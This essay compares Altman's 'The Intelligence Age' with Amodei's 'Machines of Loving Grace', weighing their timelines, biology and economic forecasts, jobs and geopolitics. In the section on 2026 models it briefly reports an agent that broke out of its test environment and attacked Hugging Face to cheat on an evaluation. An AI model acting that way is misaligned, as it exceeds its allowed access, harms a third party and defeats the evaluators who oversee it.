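# Sam Altman's "The Intelligence Age" and Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" compared

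## The two essays and their timelines

"The Intelligence Age" and "Machines of Loving Grace" are essays about the good that advanced artificial intelligence could do. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, posted the first on his personal website on 23 September 2024. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, posted the second on his own site that October. Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research until he left in 2021 to co-found Anthropic, according to e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei's Vision*.

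Altman's essay is about 1,100 words long and has no headings or notes. He asks how humanity reached "the doorstep of the next leap in prosperity" and what it needs to go further. Amodei's essay is about 14,000 words long, has 29 footnotes, and covers five fields: biology and health, neuroscience and mental health, economic development, peace and governance, and work and meaning. He asks what the world might look like if everything goes right. Altman thinks any description of the coming prosperity written today will fall short of it, whereas Amodei expected most of his details to be wrong but included them because he thought a concrete picture would advance discussion more than a hedged one.

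### Altman's argument from scale

Altman (2024) argues for a date in only a few paragraphs in the middle of *The Intelligence Age*, giving the date before the reasons. He writes that superintelligence is possible "in a few thousand days (!)" and that it may take longer, but he is confident of getting there. His argument starts with deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data. "Deep learning worked", he writes, meaning that people found an algorithm that could learn any distribution of data, or really the underlying rules that produce it. The algorithm gets predictably better at helping people solve hard problems when it has more data and more compute, meaning the chips and energy that train and run AI, and people keep putting more resources in. Altman grants that many details remain but thinks it a mistake to let any one of them distract from the trend. He also expects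 AI systems to help make the next generation of systems.

These premises give much stronger support to the claim that AI will improve than to any date for superintelligence. To get a date, a reader would have to know how much intelligence each further unit of compute adds and how much intelligence counts as superintelligence. Altman partly answered the first question in his February 2025 post *Three Observations*, which says that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, or $I \approx k\log R$. If resources grow exponentially, $R = R_0e^{gt}$, then $I \approx k\log R_0 + kgt$, so intelligence grows linearly. Altman thinks the investment is worthwhile because the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months and the economic value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential". But he gives no value for $k$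 and no level of $I$ at which superintelligence begins, so the formula yields no arrival date. In a November 2024 interview, Y Combinator's *How To Build The Future*, he called the thousands of days "our hope, our guess".

Altman also does not define superintelligence. The term usually means AI far more capable than any human, but journalists defined it differently. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, took it to mean AI "smarter than humans". VentureBeat used "vastly smarter than humans", a phrase from earlier OpenAI statements. The Chinese business site Cyzone printed the full English text beside a ChatGPT translation, and announced in the headline of *Sam Altman最新雄文* that the AI singularity, a term Altman had not used, was near.

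### What Amodei means by powerful AI

Amodei defined his threshold before he said anything about its consequences. He dislikes the term AGI (artificial general intelligence, a loose label for broadly human-like ability), which he finds imprecise and weighed down with hype, and prefers "powerful AI". As Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, describes it, this is a model probably similar in form to today's large language models, with six properties:

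1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult codebases from scratch.
2. It has every interface open to a person working remotely, including text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard control and internet access, and uses them with more skill than the most capable humans.
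3. It can take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and carry them out alone, as a smart employee would, asking for clarification where necessary.
4. It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. The resources that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. The copies can work independently on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do.

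Amodei summarizes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He says it could come "as early as 2026" or take much longer, then sets the question of timing aside. He assumes it will arrive reasonably soon and writes about the 5 to 10 years after that. His best-known forecast, a "compressed 21st century" in which biology makes 50 to 100 years of progress, is about those years.

Amodei deliberately includes a delay between the arrival of powerful AI and its effects. He rejects the idea of a singularity that transforms the world in seconds or days, because even a country of geniuses would have to wait for hardware and biological experiments. He expects powerful AI to help build still more powerful AI, but he reckons in a footnote that this loop will matter less than people imagine for science outside AI, where other factors will determine the speed of progress.

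### Two clocks

Altman's "few thousand days" is the time until a technology arrives, while Amodei's 5 to 10 years is the time between a technology's arrival and its effects. Many readers compare the two numbers as if they measured the same thing. If "a few thousand" means two or three thousand, the dates are as follows.

| | Altman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Superintelligence between March 2030 (2,000 days) and December 2032 (3,000 days) | Powerful AI in 2026 at the earliest |
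| Effects | "The next couple of decades", so to about 2044 | 2031 to 2036, if powerful AI arrives in 2026 |

Amodei's second range agrees with his remark that his medical forecasts might come true "7-12 years from now", which he called consistent with an aggressive timeline. Altman's first range may be too narrow. In the Y Combinator interview, he imagined the recent rate of progress continuing for three, six or nine more years, and equated nine years with about 3,500 days, though nine years is closer to 3,290. Counting 3,500 days from the essay's publication gives April 2034.

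Amodei's essay has the more aggressive timeline. If powerful AI and superintelligence are the same thing, as Fast Company (2024) and the supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood both assume, Amodei's earliest date comes four to six years before Altman's range. Altman's phrase got the headlines, but he wrote "a few thousand" days, and even two thousand days is about five and a half years. VentureBeat thought his prediction much bolder than the five years it attributed to most experts because it relied on the figure of one thousand days, or about 2.7 years.

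That comparison is a little unfair, because it sets Amodei's earliest date against Altman's rough guess. Amodei told Bloomberg soon afterwards that 2026 was the earliest date but not necessarily the most likely one, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He could even describe a scenario in which things are blocked for 100 years. Still, he "would certainly bet in favor of this decade", which ends at about the start of Altman's range.

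It is also possible that both arrival dates are right, because Altman may have had a more capable system in mind than Amodei did. At a conference in December 2024, Altman guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less", with "a long continuation" between it and superintelligence, as Alex Heath reported in The Verge. If so, we have to judge which essay is bolder by the effects each predicts, not by the arrival dates. Amodei gives a decade for the defeat of most diseases, if things go right, while Altman writes that his triumphs will come "incrementally" and "eventually".

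### How the dates have moved

In January 2025 Amodei wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027", a line Lockwood quotes in a dated list of both men's predictions. His earliest date, 2026, was now part of the range he thought most likely. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his long essay on the risks, repeated the six-part definition a year later. In it he wrote that powerful AI could be "1–2 years away", with a "very strong chance" that it comes in the next few years. He presented this as what he had written in 2024, but one to two years from January 2026 means early 2027 to early 2028, so his earliest date had slipped by up to a year.

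Amodei's reasons had also changed. Much of his argument now relied on the feedback loop that he had confined to a footnote in 2024. AI was writing much of the code at Anthropic and might be only one or two years from building its own successor without help. He still separated the timeline for the technology from the timeline for its effects on society, many of which he said may come a few years later.

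Altman's later statements are harder to tie to specific dates. In *Three Observations* he wrote of AGI, which he called "a weakly defined term", and did not mention superintelligence. He gave one date, 2035, by which anyone should be able to draw on intellectual capacity equal to that of everyone alive in 2025. Four months later, he declared in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". He expected systems that can figure out novel insights in 2026, perhaps robots that do real-world tasks in 2027, and abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s. In September 2025 he told the German newspaper Die Welt that within "another couple of years" AI might plausibly make scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own, and that this would start to feel like superintelligence (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). That brings the date forward to about 2027, but by a fairly low standard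 that a system matching Amodei's definition would probably meet.

In 2026 Altman made stronger claims and stopped giving dates. In April he said "We believe we are very close now" in a discussion of superintelligence that OpenAI published as *Event Replay* (2026), though he acknowledged that the company might hit a wall. In July he told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) includes a reply from Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, that a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. By December, according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026), Altman was saying that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" and that he could make no confident prediction about 2029.

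Altman described a takeoff under way in 2025, the middle of the singularity in July 2026, and the eve of the singularity five months later. This backwards order doesn't mean his forecast changed, because "singularity" has no agreed threshold and he can use the word to express a mood. "A few thousand days" remains the most definite date he has given for superintelligence, and even on the shortest reading, more than three years of that period are left.

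### The definition against the models of December 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that executives thought the model could mark the moment when AI equals human capabilities. Amodei's six properties are specific enough to try to check, unlike OpenAI's slogan.

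Mathematics most clearly meets the definition. Before Astra's release, OpenAI demonstrated 16 agents solving research-level mathematics problems together, according to *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), the Chinese technology site 爱范儿's summary of Heath's TIME cover story, *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (2026). Sanders reports that on 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics beneath the cryptography that protects the internet. The case for programming is almost as clear. In January Amodei wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 had beaten every candidate who ever took one of Anthropic's engineering interviews, but he warned that writing all of the code is only part of a software engineer's job. The definition covers most relevant fields, though, and there is less evidence for the others. Altman said in December that he expects big progress in biology and medicine next,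 which implies that it has not come yet. There is also no agreed test of whether AI can write extremely good novels.

The interfaces in the second property exist. In August, OpenAI demonstrated agents working across different programs at high speed. The demonstration does not establish the much stronger claim that they do so with more skill than the most capable humans in every medium on Amodei's list. The fourth property follows almost automatically from the second, since an agent that can operate software can also operate the instruments the software controls.

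Since Amodei wrote his essay, models have changed most in how long they can work alone. Around the end of 2025, METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, found that Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability, as Amodei noted. By August 2026, OpenAI was showing a system that could do a junior AI researcher's week of work, according to 爱范儿. The two figures do not establish a trend, because METR is an outside body that reported a success rate, while OpenAI was demonstrating its own product. Still, a week falls within the span that Amodei named.

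Amodei's comparison with a smart employee holds up less well. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that in July an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Jackson pointed out that the models were still pursuing a task people had set them. That counts against calling the incident a singularity, but an employee who did the same would have failed to ask for clarification when it was needed.

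Half of the fifth property was already true when Amodei published. He observed in a footnote that the AI systems of 2024 read and wrote at 10 to 100 times human speed. He tied the other half, millions of copies, to the size he expected computing clusters to reach by about 2027, which is hard to reconcile with powerful AI arriving "as early as 2026". Collaboration works at small scale, as 16 agents on one problem have shown. Sanders reports that Altman also points to start-ups of two or three founders with a very large fleet of agents, but neither example involves millions of agents.

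Today's models most plainly lack breadth across fields and the ability to work dependably for weeks. OpenAI's own schedule is consistent with this. According to The Decoder, the company aimed for an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by early 2028. The August demonstration roughly matches the first goal, but an intern falls well short of the Nobel laureate level that Amodei describes. Amodei offered "as early as 2026" only as a lower bound, so it cannot fail as a forecast, but his January 2025 version will fail if such AI has not arrived by the end of 2027.

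## What each essay promises for science, growth and work

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei's forecasts for the years after powerful AI arrives all depend on an idea he adapts from economics. Economists ask how much more a business would produce with one more unit of labour, land or capital if everything else stayed the same, and they call the answer the marginal return to that factor. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. Amodei proposes to treat intelligence as another such factor, and to ask of any task how much being smarter helps and how soon. When more intelligence stops helping, something else has become the limiting factor. He lists five candidates:

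1. **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before.
2. **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
3. **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, even an enormously powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than people can now.
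4. **Constraints from humans.** These include laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. He thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
5. **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a square centimetre of chip can hold only so many transistors.

Chaos severely limits prediction. If a small initial error $\delta_0$ grows as $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$, a forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some tolerance $\Delta$, at $t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln(\Delta/\delta_0)$. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only $\ln(1000)/\lambda$, or about $6.9/\lambda$. If errors grow by a factor of $e$ each day, this adds about a week.

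Amodei uses these factors to argue that AI won't transform the world overnight, because it would run into physical and practical limits. He also uses them to reject the opposite view, that intelligence will add very little because data and social friction already limit the speed of progress. He credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matthew Yglesias with raising this second view as a serious concern. He replies that he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very smart people would solve much faster, especially if they could act in the world as well as analyse it. He also expects most of the limits to weaken, since AI might find a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment, or help build a bigger particle accelerator.

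Amodei doesn't weight the five factors in his framework, so the framework alone can't give an estimate of the speed-up. He bases his estimate for biology on a separate argument about how scientists make their biggest discoveries.

### The compressed 21st century

Amodei envisions a virtual biologist that designs experiments, runs them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and invents new methods. He says the most common misunderstanding is that he means a tool for analysing data.

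Amodei's first premise is that a tiny number of major discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring living things or intervening in them, such as genome sequencing, the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. He then argues that these discoveries depend on skill, since the same few researchers often make several of them and many come years after they became possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it for general gene editing. Finally, many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers can pursue them in parallel. He concludes that powerful AI could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold, which would give 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

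CRISPR suits this argument better than some of his other examples do. *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty's direct reply to Amodei's essay, reports that the price of sequencing a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021. That drop looks more like the result of two decades of engineering than of one overdue insight. Researchers who make several big discoveries may also have more money and better staff than their rivals.

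Amodei's arithmetic also has a gap. If the big discoveries drive exactly half of progress and only they speed up tenfold, biology as a whole speeds up by $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 = 5.5$ times, and the same 50 to 100 years of progress would take about 9 to 18 years. The full tenfold speedup depends on his further claim that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from these discoveries.

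His remarks about going faster still look inconsistent at first. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but "very skeptical" of 100 years in one, although 1,000 years in ten is the same hundredfold speed-up. The difference is waiting time. He thinks experiments and hardware design involve a minimum delay, because nobody can deduce every result and some things need several tries, but a great many projects can go through that delay at once. Suppose the delay is $L$ years, after which results arrive at a rate of $r$ years of ordinary progress per year. Progress after $T$ years is then

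$$P(T) = r(T - L) \text{ for } T > L, \text{ and } 0 \text{ before.}$$

With the invented values $L = 3$ and $r = 200$, eight years bring 1,000 years of progress and the first year brings none. More parallel work raises $r$ but does not change $L$. On this model the compressed century would start slowly, so a few years without new cures after powerful AI arrives would not refute the prediction.

Amodei's list of what a compressed century might bring, which he says has no rigorous method behind it, includes these:

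| | Prediction | His reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Fast-evolving hospital strains could persist |
| Cancer | Cuts of 95% or more in deaths and new cases | Some rare, difficult cancers may remain |
| Genetic disease | Prevention by embryo screening, and cures from a safer successor to CRISPR | Conditions affecting cells all over the body may hold out |
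| Alzheimer's | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
| Lifespan | A doubling, to about 150 | Nobody may be able to confirm it within the decade |
| Mental illness | Cures for most of it, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction | "Structural" conditions such as psychopathy may be harder |

Amodei supports his cancer forecast by noting that death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, so he thinks human science would eliminate most cancer this century even without AI. At that pace, the death rate would fall by 87% in 100 years, which fits his claim, but a 95% cut would take nearly 150 years.

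Amodei's forecast of a 150-year lifespan relies on a weaker trend. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century, but he acknowledges that this was mostly because fewer children died. To reach 150, scientists would have to slow ageing itself. His more direct evidence is that some drugs already extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%.

Amodei expects progress on mental illness from new drugs and genetics, finer tools for measuring and controlling neurons, better behavioural help such as an AI coach, and insights from AI research itself. For example, neuroscientists recently found a computational mechanism in the brains of mice that researchers had first discovered in AI systems. Amodei's own neuroscience work was on probes for small groups of neurons, and he says he is no expert in psychiatric disease.

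### Laboratories and clinical trials

McCarty and Amodei largely agree about what slows biology down. McCarty notes that human cells divide about once a day, that cloning a piece of DNA can take a week, and that biologists can't reliably predict whether a plant gene will make a working protein in a bacterium. But McCarty thinks scientists need faster experiments and better measurements before a superintelligence could do much for biology, whereas Amodei expects the AI to invent those tools. McCarty also quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse, on a project that failed because a rubber gasket was leaching a chemical into a cell culture. His team took six months to find the cause, and a robot would have had to notice an unexpected oily residue.

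Amodei offers AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as proof of principle. The newsletter Transformer pointed out in August 2026 that AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a huge and tidy collection of structures that biologists had spent generations producing, and that cancer researchers have no such collection.

Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks two would have been enough. If a good drug takes about a year from start to finish and companies test many at once, 5 to 10 years is enough time for a radical change in medicine.

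Ruxandra Teslo, who has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, thinks Amodei is confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her example in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* is osteoporosis. Researchers have an unusually good rat model of the disease, and 83.7% of its final-stage trials succeed, compared with an average of about 57.8%. Yet those trials enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because fractures are rare and researchers must wait for enough of them. Only two drug candidates remain in late-stage development.

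The example is good, but it doesn't quite answer Amodei, who was talking about drugs with much larger effects. A drug can be very likely to succeed and still be only modestly better than the existing treatment. If 2% of untreated patients break a bone each year and a new drug prevents every fracture, a one-year trial with 500 patients in each group should produce about ten fractures in the untreated group and none in the treated group. That result would have a probability of about one in a thousand if the drug did nothing. A reader who replied to Teslo at Asimov Press similarly argued that nobody would need a 15-year study of a miracle drug that left every patient healthy within months.

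Teslo's objection is much stronger for ageing and Alzheimer's prevention, two of Amodei's boldest promises. People in those trials would start out healthy, and the outcome that matters might be decades away. Researchers could instead measure a surrogate endpoint, a biological marker that reliably predicts the outcome, but they first need human data to show that it does. It took 12 years to get bone density qualified as a surrogate for osteoporosis trials.

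Amodei has since put more weight on regulation. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that the typical drug candidate takes 7 to 8 years to get through the regulatory pipeline, and that without reform AI will "jam or overload" the system. He wants regulators to prepare standards for accepting AI predictions of toxicity, simulated control groups and new surrogate endpoints. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) supports using AI to produce better evidence but argues that a model's prediction is not itself evidence that a drug helps patients.

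Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks Amodei is too cautious. He accepts that physical tasks will limit the speed of research, but he expects a very rich society with very smart AI to run far more experiments in parallel, design alternatives that avoid many ethical and regulatory restrictions, and spend less time protecting the integrity of each step. He also doubts that AI would stay near the level Amodei describes for five years or more while the rest of the economy carried on as normal. Amodei expects AI to build better AI, but thinks the benefits will shrink as other factors limit progress. They disagree mainly about whether much greater intelligence would keep finding ways around those factors, and no experiment on today's models can settle that.

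The results from medicine so far are modest. No drug that its makers describe as AI-discovered had reached the market by August 2026, according to Transformer. About 10% of drugs entering trials won approval in 2014, and closer to 8% have since, according to liangchang's *The Anti-Scaling Law in Biology*. Amodei himself acknowledged in August 2026 that AI companies "haven't yet delivered" on their big promises. But the missing drugs are weak evidence against his forecast, because a drug that entered the pipeline in July 2021, when DeepMind released AlphaFold's predictions for human proteins, would normally reach the market in 2028 or 2029.

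### Altman's triumphs

In a single sentence, Altman predicts that people will fix the climate, found a colony in space and discover "all of physics", and that such triumphs will one day seem ordinary (full text at Cyzone). He reasons that nearly limitless intelligence will generate great ideas and abundant energy will make them happen. He also promises personal teams of virtual experts, tutors for every child and better healthcare, and says AI will at some point help make scientific progress "across the board".

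So energy has to make up for every limiting factor on Amodei's list. More energy would help with carbon removal and rockets, but it's harder to see how it would reveal all of physics, since Amodei uses particle physics as an example of a field with plenty of cleverness but little data. A bigger accelerator might help, but somebody would have to build it, and nobody knows how many more physicists would need after that. The technology writer M.G. Siegler called the promises grandiose and vague in *An AI Call to Arms*. They are also almost impossible to test, because Altman gives no date for any of them and doesn't say what would count as fixing the climate.

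Altman was a little more specific in September 2025, though his reasoning stayed the same. "Maybe with 10GW of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer," he wrote, according to Transformer, which puts the power of the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts already. OpenAI gave more detail about the obstacles in a paper on biomedical discovery, writing that the cost of developing a drug doubles roughly every nine years.

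### Growth in poor countries

Amodei is less confident about economics than about biology, because economies involve so many human constraints. He notes that income per head is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. His "dream scenario", which he doesn't expect by default, is 20% annual GDP growth across the developing world. Ten percentage points would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help, since several East Asian economies grew about 10% a year under human planners. The other ten would come from new technology spreading naturally, as mobile phones did in Africa, and from better health.

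Amodei says 20% annual growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per head in 5 to 10 years. Ten years at that rate turns $2,000 into $2,000 \times 1.2^{10}$, or about $12,400, which is close to China's level of roughly $13,000. Five years gives only about $5,000, so the lower end of his range is too short. If the population also grows by 2.5% a year, about the region's present rate, income per head after ten years is nearer $9,700.

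Amodei also says that much of the rest of the developing world would overtake the current American level. To pass $75,000 after ten years of 20% growth, a country has to start at about $12,100. China meets that threshold, but India is far below it. The East Asian precedent may not apply either, because those countries grew by exporting manufactured goods, and Amodei warns that automation could create difficulties for countries that have not yet industrialized.

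Altman promises shared prosperity in which "everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now", but gives no growth rate to check. He also suggests that prosperity a hundred years from now would seem unimaginable to us. That could happen without superintelligence, because incomes that grow by an ordinary 2% a year multiply about sevenfold in a century.

### Work

Altman expects AI to change labour markets significantly, for good and bad, but he thinks most jobs will change more slowly than most people expect. He has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do", because people like to create and to be useful to each other. He points out that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter, and that a lamplighter who saw the modern world would be amazed by its wealth. This is a good argument that later generations won't miss today's jobs, but it leaves out what happened to the lamplighters who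 lost their jobs, and it assumes that machines won't also be able to do the new ones.

Amodei takes that last possibility seriously. In the short term, he agrees with economists who expect comparative advantage to protect workers. If AI does 90% of a job, people become much more productive at the remaining 10%, and that part expands until it employs almost everyone. In the simplest case, a worker who does only a tenth of each job can finish ten jobs in the time one used to take, so employment doesn't fall if customers want ten times as much. Even if AI is better at everything, people keep some work as long as AI is expensive to run for some tasks.

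Amodei thinks AI will eventually be so capable and cheap that comparative advantage will no longer protect people's livelihoods. If an AI system works $k$ times as fast as a person and costs $c$ an hour to run, an employer has no reason to pay the person more than $c/k$ an hour for the same work. If $k$ is 10 and $c$ is $200, the limit is $20. Altman has estimated that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, which would lower the limit to $2 after a year. People would still have a comparative advantage in some work, but it wouldn't pay enough to live on.

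At that point, Amodei wants a broad discussion about how to organize the economy. He suggests a large universal basic income, though he thinks it would probably be only a small part of the answer. He also suggests an economy of AI systems that distribute resources to people according to values people have given the systems. He is less worried about meaning, which he thinks comes mostly from relationships.

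The two men have since moved further apart on jobs, though not steadily. Altman said on a podcast in January 2025 that the whole economy would eventually transform but that "we always find new jobs" (Fortune, 2025). In May 2026 he said he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026). He had let an AI answer his messages, then gone back to answering some himself because people cared about dealing with a person. If he was wrong about entry-level jobs, the prediction in his 2024 essay that jobs would change slowly was more accurate than his later fears. By October he was again saying that AI would upend jobs, but that young people who started businesses could benefit, according to Fore's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his 'chronic disappointment'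 in Gen Z* (2026).

Amodei became more worried and more specific about jobs. He predicted that AI could replace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and push unemployment to 10 to 20%, as ifeng's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026) recalls. In January 2026 he urged AI companies to steer customers towards doing more with the same staff, which "may buy us some time" (Fortune, 2026). By June he thought that a technology that replicates human thinking so broadly might inherently cause lasting job loss. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he proposed wage insurance for people forced into lower-paid jobs, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and, if demand for labour falls permanently, long-term income support.

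Amodei's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he did not see a significant effect of AI on the American labour market (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). Unemployment was 4.2% in June and had risen no more in the occupations most exposed to Claude than in others, according to CFi.CN's *Anthropic经济主管反驳CEO* (2026). McCrory expected no clear rise in overall unemployment for at least another year, but was unsure what would happen if AI began to improve itself. In April, OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), which covers 921 occupations, similarly found no simple pattern of displacement in the early evidence.

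Young workers are the exception. According to CFi.CN, Amodei and McCrory agree that beginners in the most AI-exposed jobs are finding it harder to get hired, though McCrory regards this as a normal market adjustment. Amodei warned about these workers, but their trouble is far from proof of his forecast, since slower hiring of beginners can coexist with low unemployment for years. Puri (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* that Amodei was still giving the five-year warning in November 2026. If he counts the five years from then, the deadline has moved to late 2031.

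## Geopolitics, democracy and access to AI

Who benefits from the science and growth that AI produces will depend on who controls the AI. Amodei devotes one of his five sections to peace and governance. Altman names no country or form of government in "The Intelligence Age", and his only geopolitical claim is about chips and energy.

### Altman's argument from scarcity

Altman wants to put AI into the hands of as many people as possible. He argues that this requires cheap and abundant compute, which takes a lot of energy and chips. If people don't build enough infrastructure, he warns, AI will be a scarce resource that "wars get fought over" and "mostly a tool for rich people". A shortage would raise the price until only the rich could pay, and governments might try to seize what they couldn't buy.

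heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* noted that Altman gave no specific reason for publishing when he did. Siegler wondered whether he was trying to help close a funding round of more than $6 billion. OpenAI certainly stood to gain if readers accepted that the world needed far more compute, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

Altman's warning about the rich is only partly convincing. He later estimated that the cost of AI falls tenfold each year. At that rate, a service that costs $1,000 a month today would cost $1 in three years. Poorer people would get older models cheaply, but the newest would still go to whoever could pay most. The artist Ben Grosser made the point more sharply by blacking out most of a printout of Altman's essay. He removed the "if" and left "becomes mostly a tool for rich people", which turned the warning into a prediction.

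Abundant compute is a weaker remedy for war. Countries want AI partly because it could make them stronger than their rivals, so they care about their share of the world's compute as well as the amount they have. Doubling every country's compute would leave those shares unchanged. Altman also doesn't say who would own the new data centres, which countries would host them, or what a government could do with the ones on its territory.

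### Why Amodei wants democracies to lead

Amodei expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty more or less by its nature, but he sees "no strong reason" to think it will favour democracy or peace. AI can help both sides of a conflict, and it seems likely to make propaganda and surveillance much more effective, which would mostly help autocrats. He points out that earlier hopes of this kind failed. American policymakers thought free trade would liberalize China, and many people expected the internet to spread democracy, but it may have given autocrats an advantage.

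Amodei concludes that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, and his "current guess" at how to get it is the entente strategy. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment that makes them. It would use its lead, which might be only temporary, to achieve military superiority, and it would offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accepted, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest than fighting "a superior foe".

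The result could be an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed that year, soon after the political scientist Francis Fukuyama suggested that liberal democracy had permanently prevailed over rival ideologies.

Much of this was already familiar in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how, after ChatGPT's release, US policy circles took up the ideas that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. On this view, the United States had to stop China from building it first. Amodei's version stands out because it also offers other countries a share of AI's benefits in exchange for supporting a coalition of democracies.

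### Democracy at home

Even if democracies led autocracies in AI, the struggle between democracy and autocracy would continue within each country. Amodei thinks democracies with superior AI could counter foreign propaganda and provide information and AI services that autocrats can't block. He expects better health, education and mental health to increase support for democracy. He also argues that repressive governments survive by keeping people from realizing how many others see through them. Srđa Popović, who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, has written about how to overcome this, and Amodei imagines a superhuman AI version of him in everyone's pocket.

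China, an example Amodei himself gives, became much richer without liberalizing, which counts against the hope that better living conditions will increase support for democracy. He admits that the historical link between development and democracy is very loose.

Amodei also thinks AI could improve existing democracies. Courts rely on vague standards such as "cruel and unusual punishment", which ordinary computer code can't apply and biased people have to interpret. AI could make these judgements in a repeatable way. Amodei doesn't want to replace judges, but thinks AI could assist them and monitor courts and police for violations of rights. Researchers could also look inside a model for hidden bias, which they can't do with a judge. They would need to do this well, because a biased model could affect every courtroom instead of just one.

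Other AI systems could help citizens find common ground or make sure people receive every public service the law entitles them to. The last idea is the most modest and probably the easiest to achieve, because the law already defines what people should get.

Amodei writes that the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely", and that the entente would need "extraordinarily wise decisions" about when to use threats and when to offer incentives. He calls his ideas for better government somewhat vague and possibly "unrealistically utopian", and is much less confident in them than in his forecasts for biology.

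### How a cornered rival might react

The entente works only if its adversaries eventually accept the offer. Haydn Belfield, a policy researcher, thought they might respond with threats instead, such as sanctions, cyberattacks and blockades. In *AI #86* (2024), Mowshowitz quotes Belfield's caricature of the plan, in which the coalition tells the Chinese Communist Party that it intends containment, regime change and hegemony, and politely asks it not to do anything upsetting. Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, called this kind of rhetoric "geopolitically both naive and counterproductive".

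A rival government can accept the bargain, continue to compete or make threats. Amodei expects the coalition's growing lead to make competing less attractive than accepting. But the government will accept only if it also prefers the bargain to making threats, and its leaders may see little value in a bargain that weakens their power, however much their citizens would gain. Threats are also most useful before the coalition's lead is secure, so the dangerous period comes early.

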